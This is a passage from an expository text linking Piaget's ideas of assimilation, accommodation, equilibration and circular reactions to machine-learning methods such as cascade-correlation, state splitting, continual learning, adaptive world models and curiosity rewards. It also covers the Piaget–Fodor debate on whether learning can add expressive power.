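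Some recent memory systems for AI agents strengthen the schemas they use. *PISA* (2025) describes a memory that stores schemas outside the language model. When a task arrives, the system looks for a matching schema. If the agent completes the task with that schema, the system raises the schema's weight and so retrieves it more readily in future. *CAM* (2025), which describes another such memory, defines assimilation as fitting in new information without drastically altering the structure. But its assimilation step can create entirely new abstract categories, which many researchers would call accommodation.

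### Adding units to a network

Cascade-correlation is an algorithm that builds a neural network one unit at a time. Its inventors were trying to speed up training, not to model children. As Fahlman and Lebiere explained in *The Cascade-Correlation Learning Architecture*, ordinary training changes all the weights at once, so each hidden unit (a unit between the inputs and the outputs) has to adjust to others that are also changing. Their algorithm avoids this as follows:

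1. Connect the inputs directly to the outputs, with no hidden units, and train these weights to reduce the squared error.
2. When the error stops falling, end the training if the error is small enough. Otherwise, create a pool of candidate units. Each candidate receives all the inputs and the outputs of any existing hidden units, but does not yet affect the network's answers.
3. Train each candidate's incoming weights so that its activity rises and falls with the remaining error.
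4. Install the best candidate, freeze its incoming weights permanently and connect it to the outputs. Then retrain all the weights that lead to the outputs and return to step 2.

The score for a candidate in step 3 is

S = Σₒ | Σₚ (Vₚ − V̄)(Eₚ,ₒ − Ēₒ) |

where Vₚ is the candidate's activity on example p, Eₚ,ₒ is the remaining error at output o, and the bars mark averages over all examples.

The drawer that marginal attribution could not learn about is an example. It opens only when exactly one of two switches is on. With direct connections alone, the best prediction is ½ for each of the four switch combinations. The errors (prediction minus truth) are then +½ when both switches are off, −½ when only one is on, and +½ when both are on. A candidate that copies the first switch scores S = 0, because its activity is uncorrelated with these errors. A candidate that is active only when exactly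 one switch is on scores S = 1. Once the algorithm installs this unit, the output weights can remove the error. Fahlman and Lebiere's program solved this problem with one hidden unit after an average of 24 passes through the examples.

A much harder test was to separate 194 points on two interlocking spirals. The program succeeded in all 100 runs, after an average of 1,700 passes, and built networks with 12 to 19 hidden units. The best earlier result with standard training was 20,000 passes.

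In *Modeling Cognitive Development on Balance Scale Phenomena*, Shultz, Mareschal and Schmidt (1994) used the algorithm to simulate how children learn to predict which way a balance scale will tip. They also proposed a mapping onto Piaget's terms, which Shultz replaced in the later chapter.

| In the network | Mapping of 1994 | Later mapping |
|---|---|---|
| Processing an input with fixed weights | Assimilation, if the answer to a new problem is correct | Assimilation |
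| Training the weights to the outputs | "Assimilative learning" | Accommodation |
| Adding a hidden unit | Accommodation | Reflective abstraction |
| Falling error | None | Equilibration |

In Piaget's later idea of reflective abstraction, children reorganise at a higher level what they can already do at a lower one. Shultz's chapter describes earlier mappings as "false starts", mainly because they ignored this idea. The algorithm stayed the same between the two versions, but weight training was relabelled from assimilation to accommodation. Piaget's terms are evidently loose enough to fit the same network in more than one way. For infancy, his own text supports a third reading, in which training weights and adding new units are both accommodation, because he used the word for small adjustments as well as for the splitting of schemas.

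Adding units may not always matter. In *Development of children's seriation* (1999), Mareschal and Shultz simulated how children learn to sort objects by size and found that the simulation did not need the algorithm's full capacity to add units. In *Generative connectionist networks and constructivist cognitive development* (1996), they argued that growing networks escape the philosopher Jerry Fodor's objection that learning cannot produce a richer system than the one it began with.

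### Splitting states

Jean, a program from the University of Southern California that draws loosely on Piaget, accommodates by splitting categories. In Jean, a state is a class of situations that the program treats alike. Morrison, Chang and colleagues, in *Experimental State Splitting for Transfer Learning*, started it with only two states, "goal reached" and "goal not reached". The program acts for a while and estimates how often each action in each state leads to each other state. It then measures how unpredictable the outcome is, a quantity that Morrison and colleagues call boundary entropy:

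H(s, a) = −Σₖ p(s, a, sₖ) log₂ p(s, a, sₖ)

Here p(s, a, sₖ) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state sₖ. The program considers dividing each state at every possible threshold of every feature it senses, and scores each division by how much it reduces the entropy:

H(s, a) − min[H(s₁, a), H(s₂, a)]

It makes the split with the highest score, works out a new plan and repeats the process.

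Suppose Jean has approached an opponent 100 times and caught it 50 times. The boundary entropy is 1 bit, the maximum for two outcomes. Jean then evaluates a split at a distance of 250 metres. All 40 approaches from closer than that succeeded, but only 10 of the 60 from farther away did. The new states have entropies of 0 and about 0.65 bits. The formula counts only the lower of the two entropies, so the split scores 1 − 0 = 1. As written, it would also give the highest possible score to splitting off a single past case, because a single outcome always has zero entropy.

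State splitting resembles the way Drescher's program adds an item to a context, but Jean can set a threshold on a continuous measurement such as distance, and it replaces the old state. The search takes a lot of computation because it covers every combination of state, action, feature and threshold.

Morrison and colleagues tested whether Jean's states were useful in new situations. In a simulated military game, Jean commanded a squad that had to catch a smaller, faster one. The researchers compared how Jean learned a scenario from scratch with how it learned the same scenario after practicing another. They divided the area under one learning curve by the area under the other, so a ratio above 1 means practice helped.

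| Practice | Test | Ratio | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent always starts near | Opponent starts near or far | 1.59 | 0.035 |
| Opponent always starts far | Opponent starts near or far | 0.97 | 0.557 |
| Opponent starts near or far, open field | Same, with a hill in the way | 1.53 | 0.003 |

Jean learned nothing from practice with distant opponents because they usually saw it coming and fled, so it hardly ever reached the goal. A program that learns by splitting states needs some successes before it can learn what distinguishes them from failures.

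### When accommodation destroys earlier schemas

Changing a trained network's weights can erase what it has learned, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. This can happen even in a network with two inputs, "is a bird" and "is a penguin", and one output, "can fly". After the network trains on robins, the weight from "is a bird" is 1 and the weight from "is a penguin" is 0. It then trains on penguins, which do not fly, using the rule given earlier with η = 0.1.

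| | Weight from "bird" | Weight from "penguin" | Output for a robin | Output for a penguin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on penguins | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| After one step | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| After many steps on penguins only | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| After many steps on both, alternating | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Both inputs are active for a penguin, so the rule divides the correction equally between them. The network learns that penguins don't fly but loses half of what it had learned about robins. It can represent both facts, as the last row shows, but it reaches the right weights only if robins keep appearing during training.

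In Piaget's terms, this is accommodation with too little resistance from assimilation. The infants he studied could still suck the breast after learning to suck a thumb. He wrote that adapting to something new also involves preserving the new acquisition and reconciling it with the old ones. Gradient descent on new examples alone has no mechanism for reconciling them with earlier learning.

*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) divides the remedies into three families. Some methods penalise changes to weights that were important for earlier tasks, which is close to Piaget's idea of resistance. Others mix old examples with the new ones, as in the last row of the table. Others preserve the existing capacity and add more for new tasks. Cascade-correlation partly does this, since it never changes a hidden unit after installing it. But it keeps retraining the weights leading to the outputs,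 so learning about the penguin could still interfere with what the network learned about the robin.

These methods usually assume that someone marks where one task ends and the next begins, but infants have to learn without such marks. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* points out that most real settings also lack them, and that standard methods then either perform worse or need an extra mechanism to detect when the task changes.

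### New facts that fit old knowledge

Some new facts cause no interference. In the example above, training on a cardinal, a bird that flies, would change nothing because the output is already right. Experiments on rats suggest that brains also treat new facts differently depending on how well they fit existing knowledge.

Tse and colleagues (2007), in *Schemas and memory consolidation*, trained rats in an arena 1.6 metres square with a different flavour of food buried at each of six places. A rat tasted one flavour in a start box and then had to find more of it. The rats improved gradually over 16 sessions. The researchers then replaced two of the flavours and their places with new ones and gave the rats one trial with each. The next day, the rats searched at the correct new place far more than elsewhere.

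The day after that, the researchers destroyed most of the hippocampus in ten of the 18 rats. The hippocampus is a brain structure that forms new memories quickly, and many neuroscientists thought that the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, took weeks to store such memories on its own. After recovery, the ten rats still remembered both the original pairs and the new ones, though they could not learn more pairs. Something outside the hippocampus had therefore stored the new pairs within 48 hours. In another group, removing the hippocampus three hours after the trials erased the rats' memory of the new pairs.

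To check whether the rats had simply become better at the task in general, Tse and colleagues trained nine other rats in two arenas. In one, each flavour kept its place, while in the other the pairings changed every two sessions. The rats then had one trial with each of two new pairs in each arena. A day later, they remembered the new pairs only from the arena where the old pairings had been consistent. This control matters because rats can improve at such tasks without learning the pairs. In *Offline generative network reconfiguration guides insight-like accelerated learning by assimilation into schema*, rats in a similar maze improved from about 18% to 56% in ten days, mainly by learning rules such as not revisiting an arm.

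Later research found a similar advantage in people. *Motor cortical areas facilitate schema-mediated integration of new motor information into memory* cites studies of memory for faces and locations, objects and scenes, and film clips. In all this work, however, "schema" means a body of connected knowledge, which is closer to Bartlett's use of the word than to Piaget's, which refers to a pattern of action.

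The rat results challenged a 1995 theory by McClelland and two colleagues, which held that the neocortex must learn slowly to avoid catastrophic forgetting, while the hippocampus learns quickly and then replays its memories. In *Incorporating Rapid Neocortical Learning of New Schema-Consistent Information Into Complementary Learning Systems* (2013), McClelland tested whether the network from the 1995 work had to learn slowly. The network had learned facts about eight living things: two trees, two flowers, two birds and two fish. McClelland then trained it on one new item at a time, with the same settings for each. It learned about a trout or a cardinal very rapidly and with little interference. Learning about a penguin, which swims like the fish but is otherwise a bird, took many more presentations and considerably damaged what the network had learned about related items.

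The network changed its weights to learn the trout and the cardinal, even though both look like clear cases of assimilation. In a second simulation, consistent items caused large changes in the critical connections that link new information to existing knowledge, while inconsistent items did not. A new item needs connections to the features that the network already uses for birds or fish, and the network can build those connections quickly when the features suit the item. This is evidence against equating assimilation with processing that doesn't change the weights. The 1994 idea of "assimilative learning", in which weights change within an existing structure, describes the result better.

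### World models that adapt after training

Engineers usually train a network, then freeze its weights before deploying it. In Piaget's theory, infants have no separate training phase, because every use of a schema is also a chance to adjust it. In his terms, a frozen network would assimilate without accommodating, which he considered impossible in a living creature.

World models used for planning are usually frozen too. *AdaJEPA* (Wang, Bounou and colleagues, 2026) lets one keep learning while it acts. The model predicts the features of the next image. The program plans a series of actions towards a goal image, carries out the first part of the plan, compares the result with the model's prediction, and updates the model's weights before planning again. The loss is the squared difference between predicted and observed features, averaged over recent transitions, usually the last five. To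 guard against collapse, the program treats the observed features as constants during training. It takes one step of gradient descent, usually changing only the last layers of the encoder and the predictor. This adds 0.01 to 0.03 seconds to each round of planning.

In one set of tests, the model had to move an object through a maze. The table shows the success rate for one of the two planning methods.

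| Maze | Frozen model | Adapting the last layers | Adapting the predictor's first layer and the encoder's last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 82.7 | 83.3 | 84.0 |
| Lighter object | 77.3 | 80.0 | 82.0 |
| Stronger damping | 77.3 | 77.3 | 78.7 |
| New layout | 53.3 | 66.0 | 78.7 |

The results varied by several percentage points between sets of test episodes, so only the improvement on new layouts is clearly large. When pushing blocks, adapting also raised the success rate of a model trained on only 1,000 recordings of a single shape from 28.1% to 60.8% with that shape. A frozen model trained on 16 times as much data reached 43.5%.

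Wang and colleagues also trained a decoder to turn the model's predictions back into images. It sometimes drew an unfamiliar red block as grey, the colour used in training, or an unfamiliar shape as a similar one from training. This looks like Piaget's assimilation, but the decoder had learned only from the training images, so the familiar colours and shapes may have come from the decoder and not from the world model.

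The model starts each new attempt from the same pretrained weights, so it never accumulates what it learns. It avoids catastrophic forgetting only because it discards every change. Wang and colleagues suggest combining their method with continual learning, which would bring back the problem of preserving old knowledge.

Even frozen models have some flexibility. The frozen model coped well with the lighter object and the stronger damping, and Wang and colleagues suggest that it may have adjusted to the new physics using the three most recent frames in its input. Such an adjustment changes the network's activity but not its weights, and it lasts only as long as those frames remain in the input. An agent with an external memory can retain more information, but its network still processes everything in the same way.

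### Whether a loss can stand for equilibration

Researchers have no agreed formula for equilibration. Some, like Johnston, treat it as part of assimilation and accommodation. Others have tried to define it but disagree about whether falling error is enough to count as equilibration.

Shultz's chapter treats error reduction in cascade-correlation as equilibration. An error corresponds to a conflict between what the child expects and what happens, and the network reaches equilibrium when the error stops falling. If the error is still large at that point, the network's current structure can't reduce it further, and the algorithm adds a unit. This matches Piaget's view that a balance is only temporary if the child's way of understanding is inadequate. It also makes the theory measurable, which helps answer critics who call Piaget's account of change hopelessly vague.

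Di Paolo, Barandiaran and colleagues (2014), in *Learning to perceive in the sensorimotor approach*, describe equilibration as closing a cycle of actions. They use Piaget's own notation:

A × A′ → B; B × B′ → C; … ; Z × Z′ → A

A is an action by the infant, and A′ is the part of the world that the action needs. Sucking (A) at the breast (A′) leads to swallowing (B), swallowing milk (B′) leads to breathing (C), and eventually the infant is ready to suck again. The cycle is in equilibrium if it keeps returning to its start. An obstacle or a gap can interrupt it, and the infant then has to reorganise. A baby given a bottle for the first time may struggle to drink from it, but eventually develops one cycle for the breast and another for the bottle. Di Paolo and colleagues consider complete equilibrium unattainable because the infant would have to anticipate every possible disturbance.

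The two definitions give different results when a baby sucks a puppet. A world model could learn to predict perfectly that sucking a puppet produces no milk, reducing its error to zero. But the cycle would still be broken, because the baby has nothing to swallow. The baby has to learn to treat puppets as things to grasp and chew, not to suck. Prediction error measures whether the model predicts correctly, while the cycle depends on whether the action works for the infant. *Levels and Norm-Development* argues that equilibration also creates new standards for what counts as working.

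Engineers can add a goal to a prediction loss, as Wang and colleagues do when their model plans towards an image. But a person chooses that image, whereas a hungry infant needs no one to give it a reason to suck. A prediction loss can also be very low for the wrong reason, as when an encoder collapses. Training on such a loss only reduces the error that novelty causes, while Piaget thought that novelty eventually "invites searching".

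A prediction loss captures the part of equilibration in which a failed expectation leads to a change, but it does not explain why only some failures matter to the infant. Di Paolo and colleagues address that question, but they say their principles for open-ended learning are probably not sufficient. Their cycle also does not by itself specify which change will repair a failed expectation, whereas gradient descent specifies how to change each weight once someone has chosen the loss.

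## Whether learning can produce a richer system than it began with

Cascade-correlation adds a unit to a network when training the existing weights no longer helps, and the larger network can compute functions that the smaller one could not. Piaget made the similar but much bigger claim that children build stronger cognitive structures out of weaker ones. He defended it in October 1975 in a debate with the linguist Noam Chomsky at Royaumont Abbey, near Paris. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, who sided with Chomsky, argued that learning can never make a system more powerful. Massimo Piattelli Palmarini organised the meeting and edited the proceedings, *Language and Learning* (1980).

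### Piaget's claim and reflective abstraction

According to Piattelli Palmarini's *Reflections on Piaget* (2019), Piaget said that children inherit only the functioning of intelligence, which creates structures by organising their actions on objects. Each new structure contains the previous one and adds something to it, as when repeated addition leads to multiplication.

Piaget called the process behind these advances reflective abstraction. In his 1968 lecture, he explained it with a story about a friend who became a mathematician. As a small boy, the friend lined up some pebbles and counted ten. He counted them from the other end, then arranged them in a circle and counted in both directions, and always got ten. He had discovered that a sum doesn't depend on the order of counting. Piaget pointed out that the pebbles had no order until the boy gave them one, so the boy had learned something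 about his own actions. By contrast, a child who lifts objects and finds that big ones are usually heavier learns about the objects themselves.

Piaget called this kind of abstraction "reflective" because the child transfers a pattern from action to thought and reorganises it there. He traced it to how infants coordinate their actions. When Laurent knocked his father's hand aside and then reached for the matchbox, he was already putting a means before an end, and Piaget saw such sequences as a root of the logical idea of order.

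Chomsky did not believe that sensorimotor intelligence could explain grammar. To turn "The man who is here is tall" into a question, English speakers move the second "is" to the front. Moving the first "is" would be simpler, but that gives "Is the man who here is tall?", and Chomsky said that children never make this mistake. He concluded that they are born prepared for rules that depend on the structure of a sentence. Piaget objected that anyone who relies on innate knowledge has to trace it back through evolution as far as protozoa. Chomsky replied that biologists attribute eyes and arms to genes even though protozoa have neither.

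### Fodor's argument

Fodor's argument applies to all concepts, not just to grammar. The linguist Norbert Hornstein, who defends Fodor, illustrates it in *Fodor on Concepts* (2013) with an invented word, "miv". A learner guesses which cards are miv and is told after each guess whether the guess was right. If "miv" means red and round, the learner has to consider that hypothesis, which requires already having the concepts "red" and "round" and a way to combine them. The learner uses the feedback only to choose among hypotheses it can already form.

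The general argument has two premises and two conclusions:

1. Learning a concept means forming hypotheses about what its instances have in common and testing them against examples.
2. A learner can test a hypothesis only if it can already state that hypothesis in its present system of concepts.
3. The correct hypothesis therefore expresses the new concept in terms the learner already has.
4. Learning therefore changes what the learner believes, but cannot add to its expressive power, the range of things it can state.

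Piattelli-Palmarini gives an example from logic. A learner without the concept "all" can record that this swan is white, and that one, and the next. No number of such records is equivalent to "all swans are white", and the learner cannot test that hypothesis because it cannot state it.

The argument allows that adults may have concepts newborns lack. Rule and Piantadosi (2025), in *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*, note that Fodor distinguished learning a concept from acquiring it in some other way, such as through maturation or a blow to the head. For Fodor, learning requires a rational connection between the evidence and the concept. He later made the much stronger claim that even "carburettor" must be innate, because hardly any everyday concepts can be defined in simpler terms. Many people find this absurd, and Fodor wrote in 1981 that he was not convinced. But his case against Piaget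 depends only on the four steps above.

### Does reflective abstraction escape the argument?

Piaget's own example of multiplication is a good test of whether learning can produce a richer system. A learner that can add can work out three fours as 4 + 4 + 4. To write a general rule for *x* times *y*, it also needs a way to express "do this *x* times", because the number of additions depends on *x*. On Piaget's account, children repeat actions long before they can think about repetition, and reflective abstraction turns this pattern of action into something they can think about. They would take the new idea from what they already do, so they would not have to state it in order to test it.

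Fodor's side replies, in Piattelli-Palmarini's version, that a learner reworking its old concepts either combines them, which adds no power, or arrives at a new one by luck, which is not learning. The second half of this argument is less convincing than the first, because copying a pattern from action into thought need not depend on luck. But Piaget never specified such a process in enough detail to show that it would pick out repetition rather than some other feature of the action, which leaves reflective abstraction as vague as equilibration in this respect.

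Seymour Papert, who later supervised Drescher, challenged the idea of innateness itself. In *Artificial Intelligence and General Development Mechanisms*, Papert (1980) described a perceptron, a simple learning machine that classifies images of black figures on a white background. Each of its many detectors tests whether one tiny region has a certain property. The machine compares a weighted sum of the results with a threshold and learns by changing the weights. No detector covers a whole figure, yet the machine can learn to tell whether an image contains fewer than a given number of blobs.

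It can do this because of a theorem by Leonhard Euler. If the blobs have straight edges and right-angled corners, each outward corner can count as +1 and each inward corner as −1. A square has four outward corners, and an L-shape has five outward and one inward, so both total 4. Every blob without holes totals 4, so two blobs total 8, and a threshold of 6 separates one blob from two. The method fails when blobs have holes, because a square hole contributes −4. A square ring next to a solid square has the same total as a solid square alone. This is consistent with a theorem listed in *Minsky and Papert's Analysis* that perceptrons with limited detectors cannot tell in general whether a figure is connected.

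Papert asked whether the idea of number is innate in this machine. Nothing in the wiring resembles it, but the wiring and Euler's theorem together guarantee that the machine can learn it. He concluded that the idea is innate in some senses and not in others, and that researchers should look for simpler precursors from which adult ideas develop. As Piattelli Palmarini tells it, Chomsky and Fodor replied that a machine that applies a concept correctly has that concept, even if no one can find it in the wiring. Chomsky also demanded that anyone who believed in a general mechanism of development propose one precise enough to study.

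### Growing networks, bootstrapping and learning without hypotheses

In *The neural basis of cognitive development*, Quartz and Sejnowski (1997) drew on neuroscience to answer Fodor, arguing that activity caused by the environment guides the growth of neural connections and that this growth progressively increases what the cortex can represent. Such a learner builds its hypothesis space as it learns, so it does not need the whole space at the start.

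A follower of Fodor can reply that the rule for growth was there from the beginning, so every network it could produce under every possible experience could in principle be listed in advance. If experience merely triggers the growth, the process is also closer to maturation than to learning. Cascade-correlation avoids the objection about maturation because it trains each new unit on the errors that remain, so the evidence shapes what the network acquires, but the set of networks it could produce is still fixed from the start.

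The psychologist Susan Carey proposed that children learn number concepts through a process called bootstrapping, which Rule and Piantadosi summarise. Children first memorise "one, two, three, four" as a string of words with little meaning. They then match the first few words to small sets of objects, which they can already represent. Finally, they generalise that each further word means one more, which lets them represent numbers they could not represent before. The philosopher Georges Rey responded that children could not make this generalisation unless they were already able to express it. He argued that bootstrapping makes more of a child's expressive power available without increasing the total. Computer models of counting give Rey's view some support, since they reach number concepts by searching a formal language that could express those concepts from the start.

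Others reject the first premise, that all learning is hypothesis testing. People learn to shoot a free throw, and get used to a noise, without testing hypotheses about either. In Niyogi, Snedeker and colleagues' *Solutions to Fodor's Puzzle of Concept Acquisition* (2005), a collection of workshop abstracts, the psychologist Jean Mandler wrote that she knew of no evidence that infants form concepts by testing hypotheses. She proposed that they analyse what they see and redescribe it in simpler terms, such as "path" and "containment", which would let them form the concept "animal" without being born with it.

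But Mandler assumed that these simpler spatial terms are innate, so on her account infants still build new concepts from a fixed set of terms. In 2008 Fodor himself suggested that people might learn what a typical example of a concept looks like, and that the brain then produces the concept by a process that is not psychological. He was therefore willing to accept that people acquire new concepts without testing hypotheses, but he did not count the last step as learning.

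### What a network could represent, reach and use

Rule and Piantadosi treat each possible setting of a network's weights as a hypothesis, even though gradient descent does not compare a list of hypotheses. They do so because the network's design determines which settings are possible, and training only selects among them.

A network with a single threshold unit shows how strict this limit can be. The unit outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is greater than 0, and otherwise outputs 0. Exclusive-or is the rule for the drawer with two switches: the output should be 1 when exactly one input is 1. This requires that:

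- b ≤ 0, so that the output is 0 when both inputs are 0;
- w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0, so that the output is 1 when only one input is 1;
- w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0, so that the output is 0 when both inputs are 1.

Adding the two inequalities in the middle line gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, so w₁ + w₂ + b > −b. Since b is not positive, −b is at least 0, so w₁ + w₂ + b must be positive, which contradicts the last line. No weights satisfy all the inequalities, so no amount of training can find them.

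An added hidden unit *h* can output 1 only when both inputs are 1 by testing whether x₁ + x₂ − 1.5 > 0. The output unit then tests whether x₁ + x₂ − 2h − 0.5 > 0.

| x₁ | x₂ | h | Total at the output unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |

Whether the network has become more powerful depends on what counts as part of the system. The network with the hidden unit can compute exclusive-or, and the single unit cannot. But if an algorithm added the hidden unit, then the network and the algorithm together could already reach exclusive-or before the unit was added. An engineer could also include the hidden unit from the start and give its connection to the output a weight of zero. This network would behave exactly like the single unit until training changed that weight, and it could then come to compute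 exclusive-or without gaining any units.

Deep networks have many more hidden units. Each one can add a small step or bend to the network's output, and enough of them can approximate any smooth curve, much as enough short straight lines can approximate a circle. With enough hidden units, a network with one hidden layer can match any continuous relation between inputs and outputs over a limited range, to within any margin of error. This result is called the universal approximation theorem. It does not limit how many units are needed, so a network of fixed size may have too few. It also does not guarantee that training will find the right weights.

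Some choice of weights lets the network compute exclusive-or, but gradient descent may not find it. Gradient descent needs units with a smooth response, so the hidden unit here uses an S-shaped curve that passes through zero instead of a sharp threshold. If all the weights start at zero, the hidden unit outputs 0 for every input, so gradient descent never changes the weight from the hidden unit to the output. Because that weight stays at zero, gradient descent never changes the hidden unit's incoming weights either. Engineers avoid this by starting with small random weights.

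| Network | Could represent exclusive-or | Training can reach it | Can use it now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single threshold unit | No | No | No |
| Hidden unit, all weights start at zero | Yes | No | No |
| Hidden unit, random weights, before training | Yes | Usually | No |
| Hidden unit, after successful training | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Fodor's conclusion is about what a system could represent, and for a fixed network it is correct. Most psychologists who say that a child has learned something mean that the child can use it now. In the 2005 workshop abstracts, Sourabh Niyogi argued that the choice between counting every concept a child could ever reach and counting only those available now is arbitrary, and that the puzzle disappears once people recognise this. A commenter on Hornstein's post made the related point that if "innate" covers everything a brain could represent, then calling "carburettor"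 innate means only that a human brain can represent it and a cat's cannot.

Rule and Piantadosi propose to measure possession by degree. They define T(c) as the total information needed to specify a concept *c*, and R(c) as the part the learner still has to get from its environment:

degree of possession of c = T(c) − R(c)

For example, there are 16 possible rules that assign 0 or 1 to the four combinations of two inputs. Picking out exclusive-or takes log₂ 16 = 4 bits. A learner with no preference among the rules starts with R = 4, so its degree of possession is 0. After it has seen the right answer for three combinations, two rules still fit, so R is 1 and the degree of possession is 3. The learner can still represent the same 16 rules.

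Rule and Piantadosi also argue that human minds can already express any computation, which would mean that learning cannot add expressive power. Their evidence is that people can reason about programming languages and other systems with this power. But those people are adults, so this does not show that newborns have the same power. Their argument about limited memory is more useful for Piaget. Suppose a mind can combine only five symbols at once, and a concept needs six. If the mind names two groups of three, it can express the concept with two symbols. Fodor accepted that such limits matter in practice but thought them theoretically uninteresting. For Piaget they matter a great deal, because a child can overcome them by building on earlier knowledge, and can then form ideas that were previously out of reach.

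### Innate machinery and innate content

*Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (Aw, Kotar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes innate machinery, meaning a way of learning such as an architecture or an objective, from innate content, meaning something already represented, such as the concept of an object. When Piaget said at Royaumont that only the functioning of intelligence is hereditary, he was making a claim about machinery. But in his theory newborns also have reflexes, so they start with some content in the form of actions.

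| | Piaget's newborn | A typical world model |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery | A tendency to repeat actions; assimilation and accommodation | Architecture, training objective and gradient descent |
| Content | Reflexes such as sucking and grasping | Usually none, if training starts from random weights |
| Source of experience | Largely the infant's own actions, along with what caregivers do | Data that engineers select, or a robot's own actions |

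The machinery a system learns with can include some assumptions about the world, just as built-in content does. For example, an image network that applies the same weights at every position treats a cup on the left like a cup on the right. Its design includes the assumption that things look alike wherever they are, even if it was given no information about cups. In *Can connectionism save constructivism?* (1998), the psychologist Gary Marcus argued that a well-known group of neural network models of development also depended on representations that their designers had built in. The network that learned about penguins shows how easily this can happen, since it began with an input that already meant "is a bird".

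Spelke and other defenders of core knowledge hold that infants start with content of this kind, including a system for representing objects. Fodor's argument cannot settle whether infants do, because it requires only that a learner's initial system be able to express everything the learner will ever express. A general-purpose architecture might do this without containing any concept of an object.

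The choice of data can also give a model some of its designers' knowledge. Someone who photographs a cup usually puts the whole cup near the centre of the picture, which makes it easier for a network to learn about cups. Aw and colleagues report that most self-supervised methods learn much less from video recorded by cameras on children's heads than from curated collections of photographs. No one selected images for Piaget's infants, but they could change what they saw by turning their heads, reaching for things and repeating actions that had interesting results.

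## Repeating and varying actions: circular reactions and artificial curiosity

Infants shape their own experience partly through circular reactions, a term that Johnston traces to the psychologist James Mark Baldwin in 1895. A program that explores without an assigned task also needs a rule for choosing its actions, because its world model learns only from the data it receives.

### Three kinds of circular reaction

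Laurent's thumb-sucking was a primary circular reaction, because it affected his own body. It began by accident, when someone laid Laurent's hand on his cheek and he managed to catch his fingers in his mouth. According to Ginsburg and Opper, the accident mattered because it gave him something to use his sucking schema on. When the hand fell out, he wanted to start again.

In a secondary circular reaction, the effect lies outside the body. At three months and 13 days, Laurent happened to hit a chain attached to his rattles. He grasped it and swung it gently, which made a faint sound, and then shook it harder and harder, laughing loudly. Ginsburg and Opper call these reactions conservative because, although he varied the force, he was still pursuing an effect he had already discovered.

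In a tertiary circular reaction, the infant varies the action to see what will happen. At ten months, Laurent discovered that he could drop a soap case, but at first only letting go interested him. Eight days later he dropped a piece of bread and watched it fall. The next day he lay on his back and dropped a toy swan, a box and other things with his arm in different positions. When something landed in a new place, such as his pillow, he dropped it there two or three more times before changing the position again. Once the swan fell near his mouth. He usually sucked it, but this time he only opened his mouth, and he dropped the swan three more times.

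Piaget explained this interest with a principle of moderate novelty. At six weeks, Laurent examined the hood of his bassinet from one end to the other. During his third month, he looked at it only when something moved unusually or he noticed a new detail, such as a pleat in the cloth. Piaget concluded that infants ignore what is too familiar, and that they also ignore what is too new because it matches none of their schemas.

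The principle implies that infants become interested in more things as they learn. A newborn has few schemas, so most events are too new to be interesting. Piaget argued that as schemas multiply, the gap between the new and the familiar shrinks. Novelty then "becomes a problem and invites searching" instead of being an annoyance to avoid.

### Infants and the mobile

In 1969, Carolyn Rovee-Collier and a colleague tested groups of infants with an arrangement much like Laurent's string and rattle. As Kelso and Fuchs (2016) describe it, 18 infants aged nine to 12 weeks lay under a mobile with seven to ten wooden figures. The researchers first recorded how much each infant kicked while watching the mobile. They then looped a silk cord around the infant's ankle so that kicking moved the mobile, and harder kicks moved it more. Finally, they observed the infant again without the connection. According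 to Lancaster University's *Mobile conjugate reinforcement*, infants between two and six months old learn the connection in their first session, though how quickly they learn varies with age.

Infants might kick more simply because a moving mobile excites them, which was Piaget's worry about Laurent. To test whether they have learned that kicking moves the mobile, researchers can check whether infants move the connected limb more than the others and whether they keep moving it after the mobile is disconnected. *Effects of Gahvora Cradling on Learning, Motor Behavior, and Expression of Affect* reports that three-month-olds in Tajikistan who had spent most of their lives bound in cradles kicked more in each of three successive blocks of time, favoured the tethered leg, and continued to kick more than usual after their kicks stopped moving the mobile. They had therefore learned the connection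 despite little practice at moving freely.

Infants get better with age at singling out the limb that produces an effect. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) notes that when Hama Watanabe and Gentaro Taga connected a mobile to infants' arms in 2006, four-month-olds responded more specifically with the connected arm than two-month-olds did. *Sensorimotor Contingencies as a Key Drive of Development* lists another study in which three-month-olds could single out a connected arm before they could single out a connected leg. Laurent was therefore not unusual in swinging only the connected arm shortly before he was three months old.

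These results suggest that the usual textbook age for secondary circular reactions, four to eight months, is too late. Infants may also control their own bodies earlier than textbooks imply. *Development of body knowledge as measured by arm differentiation in infants* describes experiments in which two-week-olds, under some conditions, moved a particular arm to bring it into view.

However, infants differ widely in ways that group averages don't show. *Making the World Behave* describes a study in which infants had to lift their heads above a certain height to start the mobile, and half did not meet the criterion for learning. In another study, by Watanabe and Taga, infants who already moved their arms quickly did not move them more when the mobile responded, but slower infants did. An infant who does not speed up may not have noticed the connection, or may already have been moving the mobile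 as much as they wanted.

### Three rewards for curiosity

To make a reinforcement learning program explore without a task, engineers can calculate its reward from how well its own world model predicts. The simplest rule rewards prediction error:

r = ‖ẑ(t+1) − z(t+1)‖²

Feature prediction uses this same prediction error as a loss. The model learns to reduce the error, but the program receives the most reward when the error is large, meaning that the result was surprising.

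The second rule rewards learning progress, the amount by which the error has fallen:

r = e(earlier) − e(now)

The third uses several predictors, each trained on a different sample of the same experience, and rewards disagreement among them:

r = (1/K) Σₖ ‖ẑₖ(t+1) − z̄(t+1)‖²

K is the number of predictors and z̄(t+1) is their average prediction. This reward does not depend on the actual result, so the program can calculate it before acting.

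Suppose a robot with three predictors can watch one of three lamps and must predict whether it will be lit (1) or dark (0) next. The first lamp switches on and off at random, the second alternates, and the third is always lit. The robot learned to predict the third lamp long ago. When it first saw the other two, it predicted ½ for each, so its squared error was 0.25. After some practice, all three predictors still give ½ for the random lamp. When the alternating lamp is about to light up, they give 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, which average 0.6.

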